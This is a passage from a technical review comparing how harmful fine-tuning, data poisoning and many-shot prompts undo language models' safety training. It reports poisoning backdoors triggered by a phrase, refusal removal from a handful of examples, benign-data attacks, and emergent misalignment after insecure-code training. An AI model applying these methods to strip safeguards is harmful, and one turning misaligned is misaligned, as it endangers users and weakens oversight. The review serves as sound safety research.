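Gemma 2 is the exception, since its larger versions learned less from the harmful data. Bowen and colleagues put the probability of a reversed trend in this series at 96% for the harmful requests and above 99% for the political slant, after correcting for having singled it out because of its results. They suggest the cause may be distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. The 2-billion-parameter version was also more vulnerable than other models of its size, so the reversal may reflect an unusually vulnerable small model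 rather than unusually resistant large ones. Without Gemma 2, the trend toward greater susceptibility in larger models was statistically significant on all three datasets, except after the first pass through the code backdoor data.

The score for harmful requests depends on whether the model refuses and on how specific and convincing its answer is. A large model that has lost its safeguards may score higher than a small one simply because it writes better answers. Part of the trend could therefore reflect capability rather than faster loss of safety training. Comparing refusal rates alone would help separate the two.

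Earlier evidence was mixed. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) used 100 poisoned examples to make models misjudge the tone of a text, and a model with 3 billion weights made more than twice as many errors as one with 770 million. According to Bowen and colleagues, the largest model in a second experiment in that paper, with 11 billion weights, was the least affected. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found in two 8-billion-weight models that the form of the harmful data also matters at a fixed size, so a comparison between sizes has to use the same form of data throughout.

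### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Bowen and colleagues gave every model the same amount of harmful data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, instead compared several amounts at each model size. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Models of every size learned to do this from 250 documents, but not from 100.

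The larger models also saw more clean text, in proportion to their size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues consider their result compatible with that of Bowen and colleagues. If clean data weakens the attack even slightly, the larger models must have learned more from each poisoned document to be equally affected.

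However, their other results suggest that clean data weakens the attack very little. Halving or doubling the clean text for the two smaller models made little difference. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also had little effect. If clean data barely weakens the attack, the constant number of poisoned documents implies that larger models are hardly more susceptible than smaller ones.

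This only partly conflicts with Bowen and colleagues. Gibberish is easy to learn and the pretrained models had no safety training to lose, so the experiment provides little evidence about explanations that involve suppression. The fine-tuning tests did involve safety training, but they covered only Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo and did not compare sizes within a family.

### Emergent misalignment up to 671 billion weights

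The widest range of model sizes comes from research on emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models, ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion weights, on 5,400 examples of insecure code. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. A judge scored both copies' completions of 240 unrelated sentences for alignment on a scale of 0 to 10, and they measured harm as the difference between the two copies' scores.

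The difference in alignment between models trained on secure code and on insecure code grew with model size, with a correlation of 0.67. It was close to zero in the smallest models, 2.38 points in GPT-4o and 3.74 in DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed a significant effect in both training runs. One outlier, GPT-OSS-20B, was 0.97 points better aligned after insecure code than after secure code. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models became misaligned, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90.

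Models above 200 billion parameters account for most of the correlation on code. Below that size, the evidence conflicts. Schreiber and Goldstein cite two studies. In one, which covered models from 1 to 32 billion parameters, the larger models tended to be less misaligned, though not significantly. In the other, medical data affected a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model much more than an 8-billion-parameter one.

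Unlike most many-shot tests, which use target questions similar to the shots, tests of emergent misalignment measure how far bad behaviour spreads beyond the training examples. A larger model might show the behaviour on a wider range of questions but still need at least as many examples to learn it.

### Size and safety training change together

Released models of different sizes also differ in the amount and quality of their safety training, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base version both have 671 billion weights, but insecure code lowered the base version's score by 1.82 points, about half as much as it lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment lost more of it, even after they controlled for size. Bowen and colleagues controlled for differences between model series, but not for differences in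 how a developer trained the small and large versions within a series.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) comes closer to a controlled test. The researchers trained Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters on the same amounts of safe data, from 1,000 to 10,000 examples, and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe examples. The larger models lost their safety faster at first and more slowly afterwards. The same happened when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones, so the effect isn't specific to harmful behaviour.

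The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning pulls a model back towards its pretraining, which involved far more data than its safety training. This could reconcile the fast loss of safety with Arora and colleagues' slow-moving priors, since a large model may be harder to move away from its pretraining than back towards it. But the amount of pretraining is a further confound, because models of a single size also lost safety faster at first when they had been pretrained on more data.

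Canale's results make weaker suppression look less likely as a general explanation. In Qwen 2.5 models with N weights, where N ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion, the compute needed to correct risky stated dispositions grew as N^0.48. Training on one example takes compute roughly in proportion to N, so the number of corrective examples needed fell as about N^(−0.52), and a model ten times larger needed about a third as many. The number needed to correct false answers fell faster, partly because the larger models started with fewer errors. However, the trend weakened among the largest models, and the tests used two-choice questions, not many-shot attacks.

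The trends for prompting and fine-tuning mostly point in the same direction, as the budget account predicts. This is weak support for the account, because larger models tend to learn more from each example in general. Greater capability could speed up learning from both prompts and training data, even if the two work through separate mechanisms.

A stronger test would train several sizes of one model on the same data and count both the shots and the harmful training examples that each size needs to reach the same NLL. Researchers could hold safety training constant by giving each size the same amount of safety data or by training each to the same refusal rate. Equal amounts of data may produce different refusal rates, so it would be best to run both versions. An easier check could use the existing Gemma 2 models. The larger ones resisted harmful fine-tuning better than the smaller ones, so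 if the budget account is right, they should also need more shots.

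## How misbehaviour grows with fine-tuning

According to the strict budget account, a curve of misbehaviour against fine-tuning should have the same exponent and floor as the shot curve. Testing this requires fine-tuning curves, but researchers have plotted very few for harmful behaviour. Studies of refusal mostly report success rates after one or two amounts of training, which is too few to test any formula. Researchers have much better measurements for ordinary tasks such as translation, where the loss follows a formula like the one for shots.

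### What the horizontal axis should count

A shot curve counts examples. In fine-tuning, the number of updates to the weights also depends on the passes over the data and the batch size:

steps = examples × passes / batch size

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also matters. Experiments often change several of these factors at once. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 (7B) on 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples, always with five passes over the data and batches of 10, so the number of steps rose with the number of examples, from 5 to 25 to 50. If a larger dataset did more damage, the cause could be the extra examples or the longer training.

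O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) separated the effect of new examples from that of repeated passes in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 and Llama models on companies' datasets for harmless tasks and measured the NLL of held-out answers. With 5,000 examples, the NLL was lowest after about two passes. It then rose in every run and by the eighth pass was 40% to 120% higher on the harder tasks. For the same total number of readings, training on 10,000 examples gave a lower NLL than repeating 5,000 in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average.

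A curve plotted against passes can therefore turn back up, unlike the power law for shots. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) similarly notes that existing laws for search models assume the model sees each example once, so they cannot predict overfitting.

In these runs, automatic judges rated the answers after eight passes at least as highly as those after two, so behaviour did not follow the NLL. A model fine-tuned on harmful examples might likewise keep complying while the NLL of a particular harmful answer rises.

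Differences in learning rate also make results harder to compare. O'Neill and colleagues found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about 33 times the best rate for training all the weights. When Qi and colleagues trained on harmless data, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to safety. *DataRx* (2026) reports that a Mistral model became substantially less safe even at a low rate. A count such as "ten examples" therefore defines an amount of fine-tuning only if the researcher also gives the number of passes, the batch size and the learning rate.

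### Power laws for ordinary fine-tuning

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much pretraining helps a model learn a new kind of text. They trained models on Python code, some from scratch and some after pretraining on ordinary text. They then calculated how much extra code a model trained from scratch would need to match the pretrained one. When fine-tuning data was scarce, this "effective data transferred" followed

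D_T = k D^p N^q

where D is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters and N is the number of weights. For models pretrained on text, k was 19,000, p was 0.18 and q was 0.38. Adding code in other languages to the pretraining raised k to 210,000 and lowered p to 0.096, but left q unchanged.

The exponent p describes an amount of data, so it is not comparable with the α of a shot curve. Hernandez and colleagues also suggest a formula for the loss, which they get by putting D_T into an earlier law for pretraining. For a model of fixed size it has the form

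L = (a + b D^(−p))^r

While the data term dominates, the loss falls as D^(−pr). If r were 0.1, pr would be only 0.018, and ten times as much data would lower the loss by 4%. The formula is tentative, because the team found no good law for models trained from scratch on code and tested transfer only to Python. It has no finite value when D is zero, just as the plain power law for shots has none at zero shots.

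Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, fitted the loss directly. They fine-tuned models with 1 to 16 billion weights on translation and summarisation, using from 8,000 to 25 million examples. For D distinct examples, the loss followed

L = C D^(−α) + K

This is the formula for the shot curve, with training examples in place of shots. The paper describes the loss as perplexity, but perplexity can't be below 1 and most of the fitted floors are, so they are probably values of its logarithm, the per-token NLL. The table gives the fitted exponents. Prompt tuning trains a set of input vectors that go in front of the text and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

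| Task | All weights | LoRA | Prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 0.15 | 0.081 | 0.051 |
| English–Chinese translation | 0.14 | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| Summarisation | 0.087 | 0.030 | 0.025 |

With an exponent of 0.15, ten times as much data removes 29% of the loss above the floor. With 0.025, it removes only 6%.

The differences between methods are hard to reconcile with the strict budget account. On English–Chinese translation, the exponent for training all the weights is more than five times the exponent for LoRA, so at most one of them could match the exponent of a given shot curve. Part of the gap may come from the experimental design, because the LoRA runs used up to 100,000 examples and the runs that trained all the weights used at least a million. On summarisation, the floor K also differs, at 0.98 for training all the weights and 0.2 for LoRA, and a different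 floor changes the fitted exponent, as it does for shots.

A point on the fine-tuning curve also means something slightly different from a point on a shot curve. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 100 passes over a dataset and kept the best version of the model, so their curve shows roughly the lowest loss they could get from D examples, whereas a model reads the examples in a prompt only once.

*Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same form to predict the loss from fine-tuning on mixed datasets, and *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) fits it to five dataset sizes, with 32 passes over each. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, tripling the number of new examples lowered the NLL by about 20% on one dataset and 8% on another. If the floor were 0, the exponents would be about 0.20 and 0.08.

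With few examples, however, the plain power law fits badly. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, fine-tuned 30 models on datasets that ranged from 200 to about 1.6 million examples. On logarithmic axes the loss fell slowly at first, then faster, and only then settled into a straight line. A plain power law with a floor can only get flatter as D grows. They therefore proposed

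L = B / (D_0 + D^α) + K

where D_0 stands for what the model has already learned about the task from pretraining. The average fitting error was 0.007, against 0.036 for the older formula with the same number of parameters. *LENSLLM* (2025) also describes a slow phase followed by a power law.

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by D_0 makes the link to prompting clearer:

L = (B / D_0) / (1 + (D / D_c)^α) + K, with D_c = D_0^(1/α)

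The bounded power law that Anil and colleagues proposed for shots, C (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, has nearly the same shape. Both formulas are finite with no examples, start flat, bend at a characteristic number of examples and then fall as a power law to a floor. If D_0 is 50 and α is 0.5, then D_c is 2,500, and the apparent exponent, measured above the floor, is 0.08 at 100 examples, 0.25 at 2,500 and 0.45 at 250,000.

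The resemblance is real, but it is weak evidence of a shared mechanism because many learning processes start slowly and level off. Lin and colleagues' explanation for the slow start is also hard to apply to safety-trained models. In their account, the model already knows part of the task, whereas a safety-trained model rarely gives harmful answers at first because training has suppressed them.

A bigger problem is that the laws for ordinary fine-tuning don't cover the small datasets that are enough for many attacks on safety training. The smallest dataset in any of these supervised experiments had 200 examples, but ten can be enough to remove most of a model's refusals. Removing refusals may take fewer examples because the model only has to use abilities it already has, whereas learning to translate better requires new knowledge.

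### How quickly refusal disappears

Qi and colleagues provide an early curve for fine-tuning on harmful data. They tested each model on 330 harmful requests and counted the answers that GPT-4 placed in the worst of five categories. The table gives the percentage of such answers after five passes over the training data.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
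| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 | 88.8 | 87.0 | 91.8 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.3 | 50.0 | 80.3 | 80.0 |

On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the first ten examples produced nearly all of the effect, and the later differences are small enough to be chance. On Llama 2, the misbehaviour rate was still rising at ten examples but had levelled off by 50. These results fit a threshold below ten examples. They also fit a power law, because a formula with three adjustable values can pass through or close to almost any three points that fall and then flatten. Measurements at one, two and five examples would have been much more informative.

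The paper also varied the number of passes over a different set of ten examples, which were not explicitly harmful but trained the model to put obedience first. The harmful share for GPT-3.5 Turbo was 7.3% after 3 passes, 49.1% after 5 and 87.3% after 10. Plotting ln(−ln P), where P is the harmful share, against the logarithm of the number of passes gives almost a straight line with an exponent of about 2.5, although the raw percentages seem to jump suddenly. The same calculation for the deception questions on Claude 2.0 gives an exponent of 0.6 to 0.8 between 16 and 128 shots.

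That comparison is very rough, since the models, examples and horizontal axes all differ. Llama 2's rate doesn't follow such a line either. It was 54.2% after 3 passes, 72.1% after 5 and 68.2% after 10. With 100 openly harmful examples, the number of passes made little difference.

The effect also depends on the rest of the training data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 10, 50 or 100 examples of safe behaviour into the 100 harmful ones, the harmful share for GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 91.8% to 72.1%, 26.4% and 23.0%. Harmless data can also raise the harmful share, though usually by much less. One pass over Alpaca, a dataset of tens of thousands of ordinary instructions, raised it from 5.5% to 31.8%, a far smaller increase than ten harmful examples caused.

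Even when all the examples are harmless, the effect depends on which ones are used, not just how many. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an experiment in which He and colleagues fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples. Attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time when they picked examples that would change the weights in much the same way as harmful ones, compared with 13% when they picked examples at random.

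In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a curve for fine-tuning on harmless questions and answers that they altered to break the link between the opening words of a refusal and the rest of it. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 of these examples cut its share of safe answers on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 94% to 34%, while training on unaltered examples cut it only to 88%. The gap was narrower on Sorry-Bench, where safe answers fell from 79% to 14% with the altered examples and to 35% with the unaltered ones.

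Guo and colleagues also varied the number of altered examples for two models. The effect was negligible with 100 or 200 examples and had levelled off by 1,000 in both models. With more data, it weakened in Gemma 2 2B. They suggest that so much training may have damaged the model's ability to write any meaningful answer, harmful or not.

This curve looks more like a threshold than a power law, though its final reversal fits neither. But the graph shows safety scores rather than NLL, and a smooth fall in NLL can also produce a flat start followed by a steep rise in attack success, as it does when the number of shots increases. Prompts with 1 to 10 shots had no effect on safety, which is unsurprising given that even 100 training examples had almost none.

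Most other studies report success rates at only one or two data sizes, which is too few to establish any law. Testing a power law with a floor requires at least four. For example, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites an attack that removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340 examples. *DataShield* (2026) compares methods of selecting 1,000 harmless examples, and *TamperBench* includes attacks with fixed sets of 64 or 1,350 examples.

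*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) tested several dataset sizes. Performance on some tasks stopped improving at 500 examples, while performance on others was still improving at 10,000. However, the paper measured harmful ability rather than refusal.

To compare fine-tuning fairly with the shot curve, researchers would need to fine-tune on perhaps ten dataset sizes, from one example to a thousand or more. They would have to keep the number of passes over the data and the learning rate fixed, and they should measure the NLL of yes-or-no answers.

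### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* proposes that models are pulled back towards their pretraining, which would explain why so few examples can undo so much safety training. The paper calls this pull elasticity and derives it from the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives a text probability p, the text takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so a model that predicts a dataset well can also compress it well.

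The derivation treats training on several datasets as compressing them together. D_1 is the pretraining data, D_2 the much smaller alignment data (which includes safety training) and D_3 a still smaller fine-tuning set. The model learns their average, weighted by size:

p = (|D_1| p_1 + |D_2| p_2 + |D_3| p_3) / (|D_1| + |D_2| + |D_3|)

It can represent this average only up to a limited length of text, which increases with the size of the model. Let γ_1 and γ_2 measure how badly the model compresses D_1 and D_2. (The paper's formula for this measure has the opposite sign from its description in words, which is the version used here.) The theorem then gives the effect of adding a little more fine-tuning data:

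dγ_2/dl = Θ(k dγ_1/dl), with l = |D_3| / |D_2| and k = |D_1| / |D_2|

If the model had 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, its fit to the alignment data would worsen 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data, up to a constant factor. The paper compares the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

The first experiment tested whether it is easier to train a model back towards an earlier version of itself than forward towards a later one. The researchers saved three successive versions of each model during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones and vice versa. Training back gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

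The second experiment trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on safe and then unsafe examples, in the same amounts as for the Qwen models. Safety again fell quickly at first and then levelled off. The models with more safe training started out safer, but their safety fell faster and ended up lower. With five amounts of unsafe data, this curve is better than most, but the paper fits no formula to it. Both a power law with a floor and an exponential would produce a fast fall and a plateau.

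There are several reasons to doubt that these results show a pull towards pretraining. The theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas real fine-tuning comes last and normally uses only the new data. The theorem also depends on an assumption about how probability is spread within each dataset, which the paper names as its main theoretical limitation. If the three datasets had no text in common, adding to D_3 would shrink the shares of D_1 and D_2 by the same factor and raise their NLL equally. The factor k must therefore come from how the distributions overlap.

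The experiments also have simpler explanations. A later version of a model has already been through the training that produced the earlier one, so it should learn the earlier version's answers easily. Unsafe examples teach unsafe behaviour directly, so a fall in safety after training on them does not show that the model is returning to its pretraining behaviour. And if every model were returning to the same pretraining behaviour, they should have ended up about equally safe, but those with more safe training ended up less safe.

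Fine-tuning on harmless data is a cleaner test, because it does not teach unsafe behaviour directly. Safety still falls, as elasticity predicts. But the theorem depends on the amount of new data, and the 100 selected examples did far more damage than 100 random ones. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of safety as catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills as they learn new ones. This explanation requires no special pull towards pretraining.

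If elasticity is real, it is evidence against the budget account. It would make safety training easier to undo by changing the weights, but not to the same extent by adding shots to a prompt. Fine-tuning could then need far fewer examples than prompting for a reason unrelated to the amount of optimisation.

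## Theories that treat a prompt as a form of training

On ordinary tasks, extra training examples and extra shots lower the loss along similarly shaped curves, possibly because a model reading examples does something like training on them. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in small steps by gradient descent. If the examples in a prompt had the effect of such steps, the budget account would have a mechanism, because prompting and fine-tuning would differ mainly in the number of steps. Several theories describe prompting as a form of training, but in different senses.

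### One attention layer as one training step

A transformer represents each token as a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately. The attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and adds up their values, weighting each value by how well its key matches the query. In a standard transformer, the softmax function turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Linear attention, a simplification common in theoretical work, uses the raw scores as the weights.

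von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a linear attention layer can reproduce one step of gradient descent on a regression problem. The prompt contains N pairs of an input x_i and an output y_i, and the model has to predict the output for a new input x. Suppose that a simple linear model predicts Wx, with the loss

L(W) = (1/2N) Σ ‖W x_i − y_i‖²

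One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes W by

ΔW = (η/N) Σ (y_i − W x_i) x_iᵀ

This changes the prediction for the new input by

ΔW x = (η/N) Σ (y_i − W x_i) (x_i · x)

A linear attention layer can compute the same sum. The key of each example is its input x_i, the query is the new input x, and the value is the error y_i − W x_i. The layer weights each error by the match between the old input and the new one.

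For example, with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a starting W of 0 and a learning rate of 0.2, the gradient step raises W to 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1. The prediction for x = 3 then goes from 0 to 3. Attention gives 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6), which is also 3. The right answer is 6, and a second step would bring the prediction to 4.5. The attention layer's weights don't change.

Training also produces this solution. Von Oswald and colleagues trained single linear attention layers on random regression problems, mostly with ten examples each. The trained weights matched the hand-built ones except for a difference in scaling. The layers also did as well as gradient descent on inputs of a different size from those in training. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) then proved that the weights that carry out a gradient step give one such layer the lowest possible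 training loss on this kind of data.

Stacking K of these layers gives K steps of gradient descent. The trained models with two and five layers did better than plain gradient descent and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. The match was weaker with softmax attention. Von Oswald and colleagues note that their findings cover only small transformers and simple regression problems.

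In this construction, the model's depth sets the number of steps, and the prompt supplies the data for each step. Adding shots therefore enlarges the batch without adding steps, whereas fine-tuning can run for any number of steps. This fits the general idea that fine-tuning applies more optimisation, but it fits the strict budget account less well, because a larger batch mainly makes each step more accurate and cannot replace many additional steps.

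### From regression to language models

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, extended the idea to language models. If softmax is removed, the output of an attention head for a query vector q is

(W_0 + Σ v_i k_iᵀ) q

The sum runs over the tokens of the examples, with values v_i and keys k_i, and W_0 is the contribution of the rest of the prompt. Gradient descent on a linear layer similarly adds a sum of products of errors and inputs to a starting matrix. Dai and colleagues therefore describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning and call the values "meta-gradients".

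The algebra shows less than this name suggests. In the regression construction, each value is the error on a known loss, but here the values are whatever the pretrained weights produce. The derivation doesn't identify a loss that these values reduce.

Dai and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning in GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on six classification tasks with up to 32 examples. They fine-tuned only the matrices that produce keys and values, in a single pass over the prompt's examples in the same order. Prompting gave the right answer on 86% and 89%, respectively, of the test items that fine-tuning had corrected. The two methods also moved the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.19 and 0.23. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and random changes scored about 0.

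The first result is weak evidence because prompting was much more accurate than fine-tuning. On one set of film reviews, the smaller model scored 70.5% with no examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with the examples in its prompt. A method that accurate will fix most of the errors that fine-tuning fixes, even if it works quite differently.

A re-analysis by Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, makes the second result look weaker still. They point out that Dai and colleagues rescaled the attention outputs before subtracting the starting point, which creates similarity where there is none. In their worked example, two unrelated random changes score 0.25. Without the rescaling, an untrained model, which cannot learn from a prompt, scored at least as high as the trained one on four of five tasks. On a separate measure based on attention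 patterns, the trained model did better on three of the five.

Deutch and colleagues also point out that when a model reads a prompt, the change at each layer depends only on the layers before it, whereas in fine-tuning the gradient also carries information back from later layers. A version of gradient descent without this backward flow resembled prompting more closely, but the average similarity of the attention outputs rose only from 0.10 to 0.17.

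### Objections from real pretrained models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that much of this research shows that some transformer weights can carry out gradient descent on some task, but not that ordinary pretraining produces such weights, which is the claim that matters for language models. The regression models were trained only on series of input-output pairs, the same format used to test them, whereas a language model learns from ordinary text.

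The hand-built weights also look unlike real ones. In a model the size of LLaMA 7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would have to be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. Another problem is that the weights include the factor η/N, which depends on the number of examples in the prompt. In GPT-J, another language model, the weights kept changing during part of pretraining while the ability to learn from examples stayed about the same, so a convincing theory would have to work for many sets of weights.

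Shen and colleagues' most general argument is that reordering the examples in a prompt changes a language model's predictions, whereas full-batch gradient descent gives the same result in any order. Versions of gradient descent that process examples one at a time or in small groups do depend on order. The researchers tested two of these on LLaMA 7B, using ten orderings of eight news-classification examples, and found that prompting was still considerably more sensitive to order. This is strong evidence against an exact equivalence between prompting and gradient descent, though the two could still be approximately equivalent.

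They also fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on one to eight examples, with 200 passes over the data, and compared its ten most likely next tokens with those of a prompted model. The overlap between prompting and fine-tuning was smaller than the overlap between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. However, most pairs of models fine-tuned with different learning rates or numbers of passes also had little overlap, so low overlap cannot show that prompting works by a different mechanism from gradient descent.

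The accuracy figures are more useful for the budget account. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42% on news classification. Fine-tuning on 512 gave 69%, which Shen and colleagues describe as comparable to prompting with far fewer examples. An example therefore has more effect in a prompt than in training for this task, at least when training means 200 passes over a handful of examples. The reverse seems to be true for refusals, where ten training examples can have the same effect as hundreds in a prompt. If one training example is equivalent to c shots, c must be below 1 for news classification and well above 1 for undoing safety training. No single value of c fits both, so a theory of prompting as training would have to explain why c depends so much on the behaviour.

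### A prompt rewritten as a change of weights

A more recent theory keeps softmax and applies to almost any transformer. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer block with a prompt gives the same output as it would without the prompt but with different MLP weights.

Let a be the attention layer's output for the current token when the examples are absent, and a + d its output when they are present. The MLP begins by multiplying this vector by a matrix W. To reproduce the effect of the examples, a change ΔW has to satisfy

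(W + ΔW) a = W (a + d)

Many matrices do, and the smallest is

ΔW = (W d) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying this matrix by a gives W d, as required, because aᵀa is ‖a‖². The matrix has rank 1, so all its rows are multiples of a single vector. Real blocks also have a skip connection, which carries the attention output around the MLP, so the exact version of the theorem also adds d to a bias term. Dherin and colleagues made both changes at every layer of a 10-layer transformer. The altered model without the prompt matched the original model with the prompt to within about a millionth.

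The theorem is so general that it provides little evidence about learning. It holds for any prompt, including one with no examples of a task, and for any weights, including random ones. It also holds for recurrent networks, which are much worse at learning from prompts. ΔW changes as a model reads more tokens, and Dherin and colleagues write each change as a step of gradient descent. But they acknowledge that any series of additive changes can be written this way if the loss is chosen to fit. The loss becomes the ordinary squared error only under special assumptions, including linear attention and particular weights. The result is then the single gradient step of von Oswald and colleagues.

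They also compared the implicit changes with real fine-tuning on the same examples. The two lowered the test loss in similar ways and pointed in similar directions, but the transformer was again pretrained on linear regression. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the theory to every position in the prompt, to later blocks and to blocks with layer normalisation. Its tests also use linear regression.

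ΔW differs from fine-tuning mainly in that it depends on the current token, through both a and d, whereas fine-tuning must produce one change that works for every question. The model would need a new ΔW for every token it reads or writes, and it never computes or stores one. A ΔW calculated for one token has no effect on any vector at right angles to a, so it may do little for a different question.

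Dherin and colleagues tried to replace the exact weight changes for up to 100 different queries with a fixed "thought patch", a single ΔW that approximates them as closely as possible. Patches fitted to more queries worked better on new ones. They tested the method on a one-block model of linear regression. If it worked for a many-shot jailbreak on a full-sized model, researchers could compare the patch directly with the weight change from harmful fine-tuning.

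The table sets out what each theory assumes and what kind of weight change it implies.

| Theory | Main assumptions | Does the change depend on the query? | Does it outlast the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Oswald and colleagues | Linear attention, regression data | No | No |
| Dai and colleagues | Softmax removed | No | No |
| Dherin and colleagues, exact version | Almost none | Yes | No |
| Dherin and colleagues, fixed patch | One block, regression data | No, but only approximate | Yes, if someone installs it |

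None of these studies tested refusals or any other product of safety training. They show at most that some transformers can imitate a training step and that the effect of a prompt is exactly equivalent to a change in weights. Neither result implies that a long harmful prompt and harmful fine-tuning change a model in the same way.

### A toy model with an exponent of 1

Anil and colleagues offer a simpler explanation of the power law for shots, with no gradient descent in it. In their toy model, early layers condense each shot into a vector v_i. One attention head then averages the vectors of all n shots,

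h_n = (1/n) Σ v_i

and the later layers respond to the target question using this average. The probability that the attack succeeds is f(x + h_n), where x represents the question.

If the shots are random draws, h_n is an estimate of the average vector m over all possible shots. Its error has a variance of V/n, where V is the variance of a single shot's vector (strictly, a covariance matrix). A Taylor expansion of f around x + m gives the average success rate:

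E[f(x + h_n)] ≈ f(x + m) + tr(H V) / 2n

H is the matrix of second derivatives of f, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. (The paper omits the 2, which doesn't affect the exponent.) The first-order term disappears because errors in opposite directions cancel on average, but the second-order term remains because f is curved.

The success rate therefore approaches its limit with a gap proportional to 1/n. If the limit is 80% and the rate is 76% at 10 shots, it should be 78% at 20 and 79% at 40. The NLL behaves in the same way. For a limit P and a gap of g/n,

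−log(P − g/n) ≈ −log P + g / (P n)

This is the power law for shots with α = 1 and K = −log P. Anil and colleagues add that attention to the start-of-text token would produce another term of order 1/n, because that token's share of attention shrinks as the prompt grows.

The measured exponents are not all 1. They were larger in the larger Claude models, and the slopes on Llama 3.1 8B were close to zero. Some of this variation could come from setting the floor, K, too low, which leads to an underestimate of the exponent. But a curve with an exponent of 1 flattens noticeably after the first few shots, and many of the published curves keep falling. The expansion is also reliable only when n is large, so it may not describe short prompts well. Anil and colleagues left testing the mechanism to future work.

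The toy model also weakens the argument from similar curves, since prompting and fine-tuning could share an exponent merely because both average over random examples. The gradient in fine-tuning is an average over examples, so its sampling error also has a variance proportional to 1/n. This is why the expected squared error in the one-step regression construction with a fixed learning rate approaches its limit with exponent 1.

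### Behaviour that training suppresses but does not remove

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), by Wolf and colleagues, uses a more abstract framework called Behavior Expectation Bounds. It proves that, within this framework, if a model has any nonzero probability of showing a behaviour, some prompt can bring it out, with a probability that rises with the prompt's length. Safety training that makes a behaviour rarer without eliminating it therefore leaves the model open to attack.

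According to Anil and colleagues, the result assumes that language models do Bayesian inference over their context. The two-behaviour law of Arora and colleagues illustrates the reasoning. Each harmful example multiplies the odds of the harmful behaviour by a constant factor above 1, so enough examples will overcome any prior except zero. If the factor shrank quickly towards 1 as the prompt grew, the odds could level off and the argument would fail. In the tests on simple data, language models followed Bayes' rule only approximately, and small departures could matter a great deal over a very long prompt.

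Even if the assumption holds, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable prompt exists. That prompt need not be a list of harmful examples, and it may be too long for the context window. The flat curves of Ackerman and Panickssery's retrained Llama are compatible with the theorem, since a different or much longer prompt might still succeed. Developers need to know how long the prompt must be, and the theorem does not give that length.

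The theorem does not cover changes to the weights either, so it cannot show whether prompting and fine-tuning exploit this weakness in the same way.

### Power laws made of exponentials

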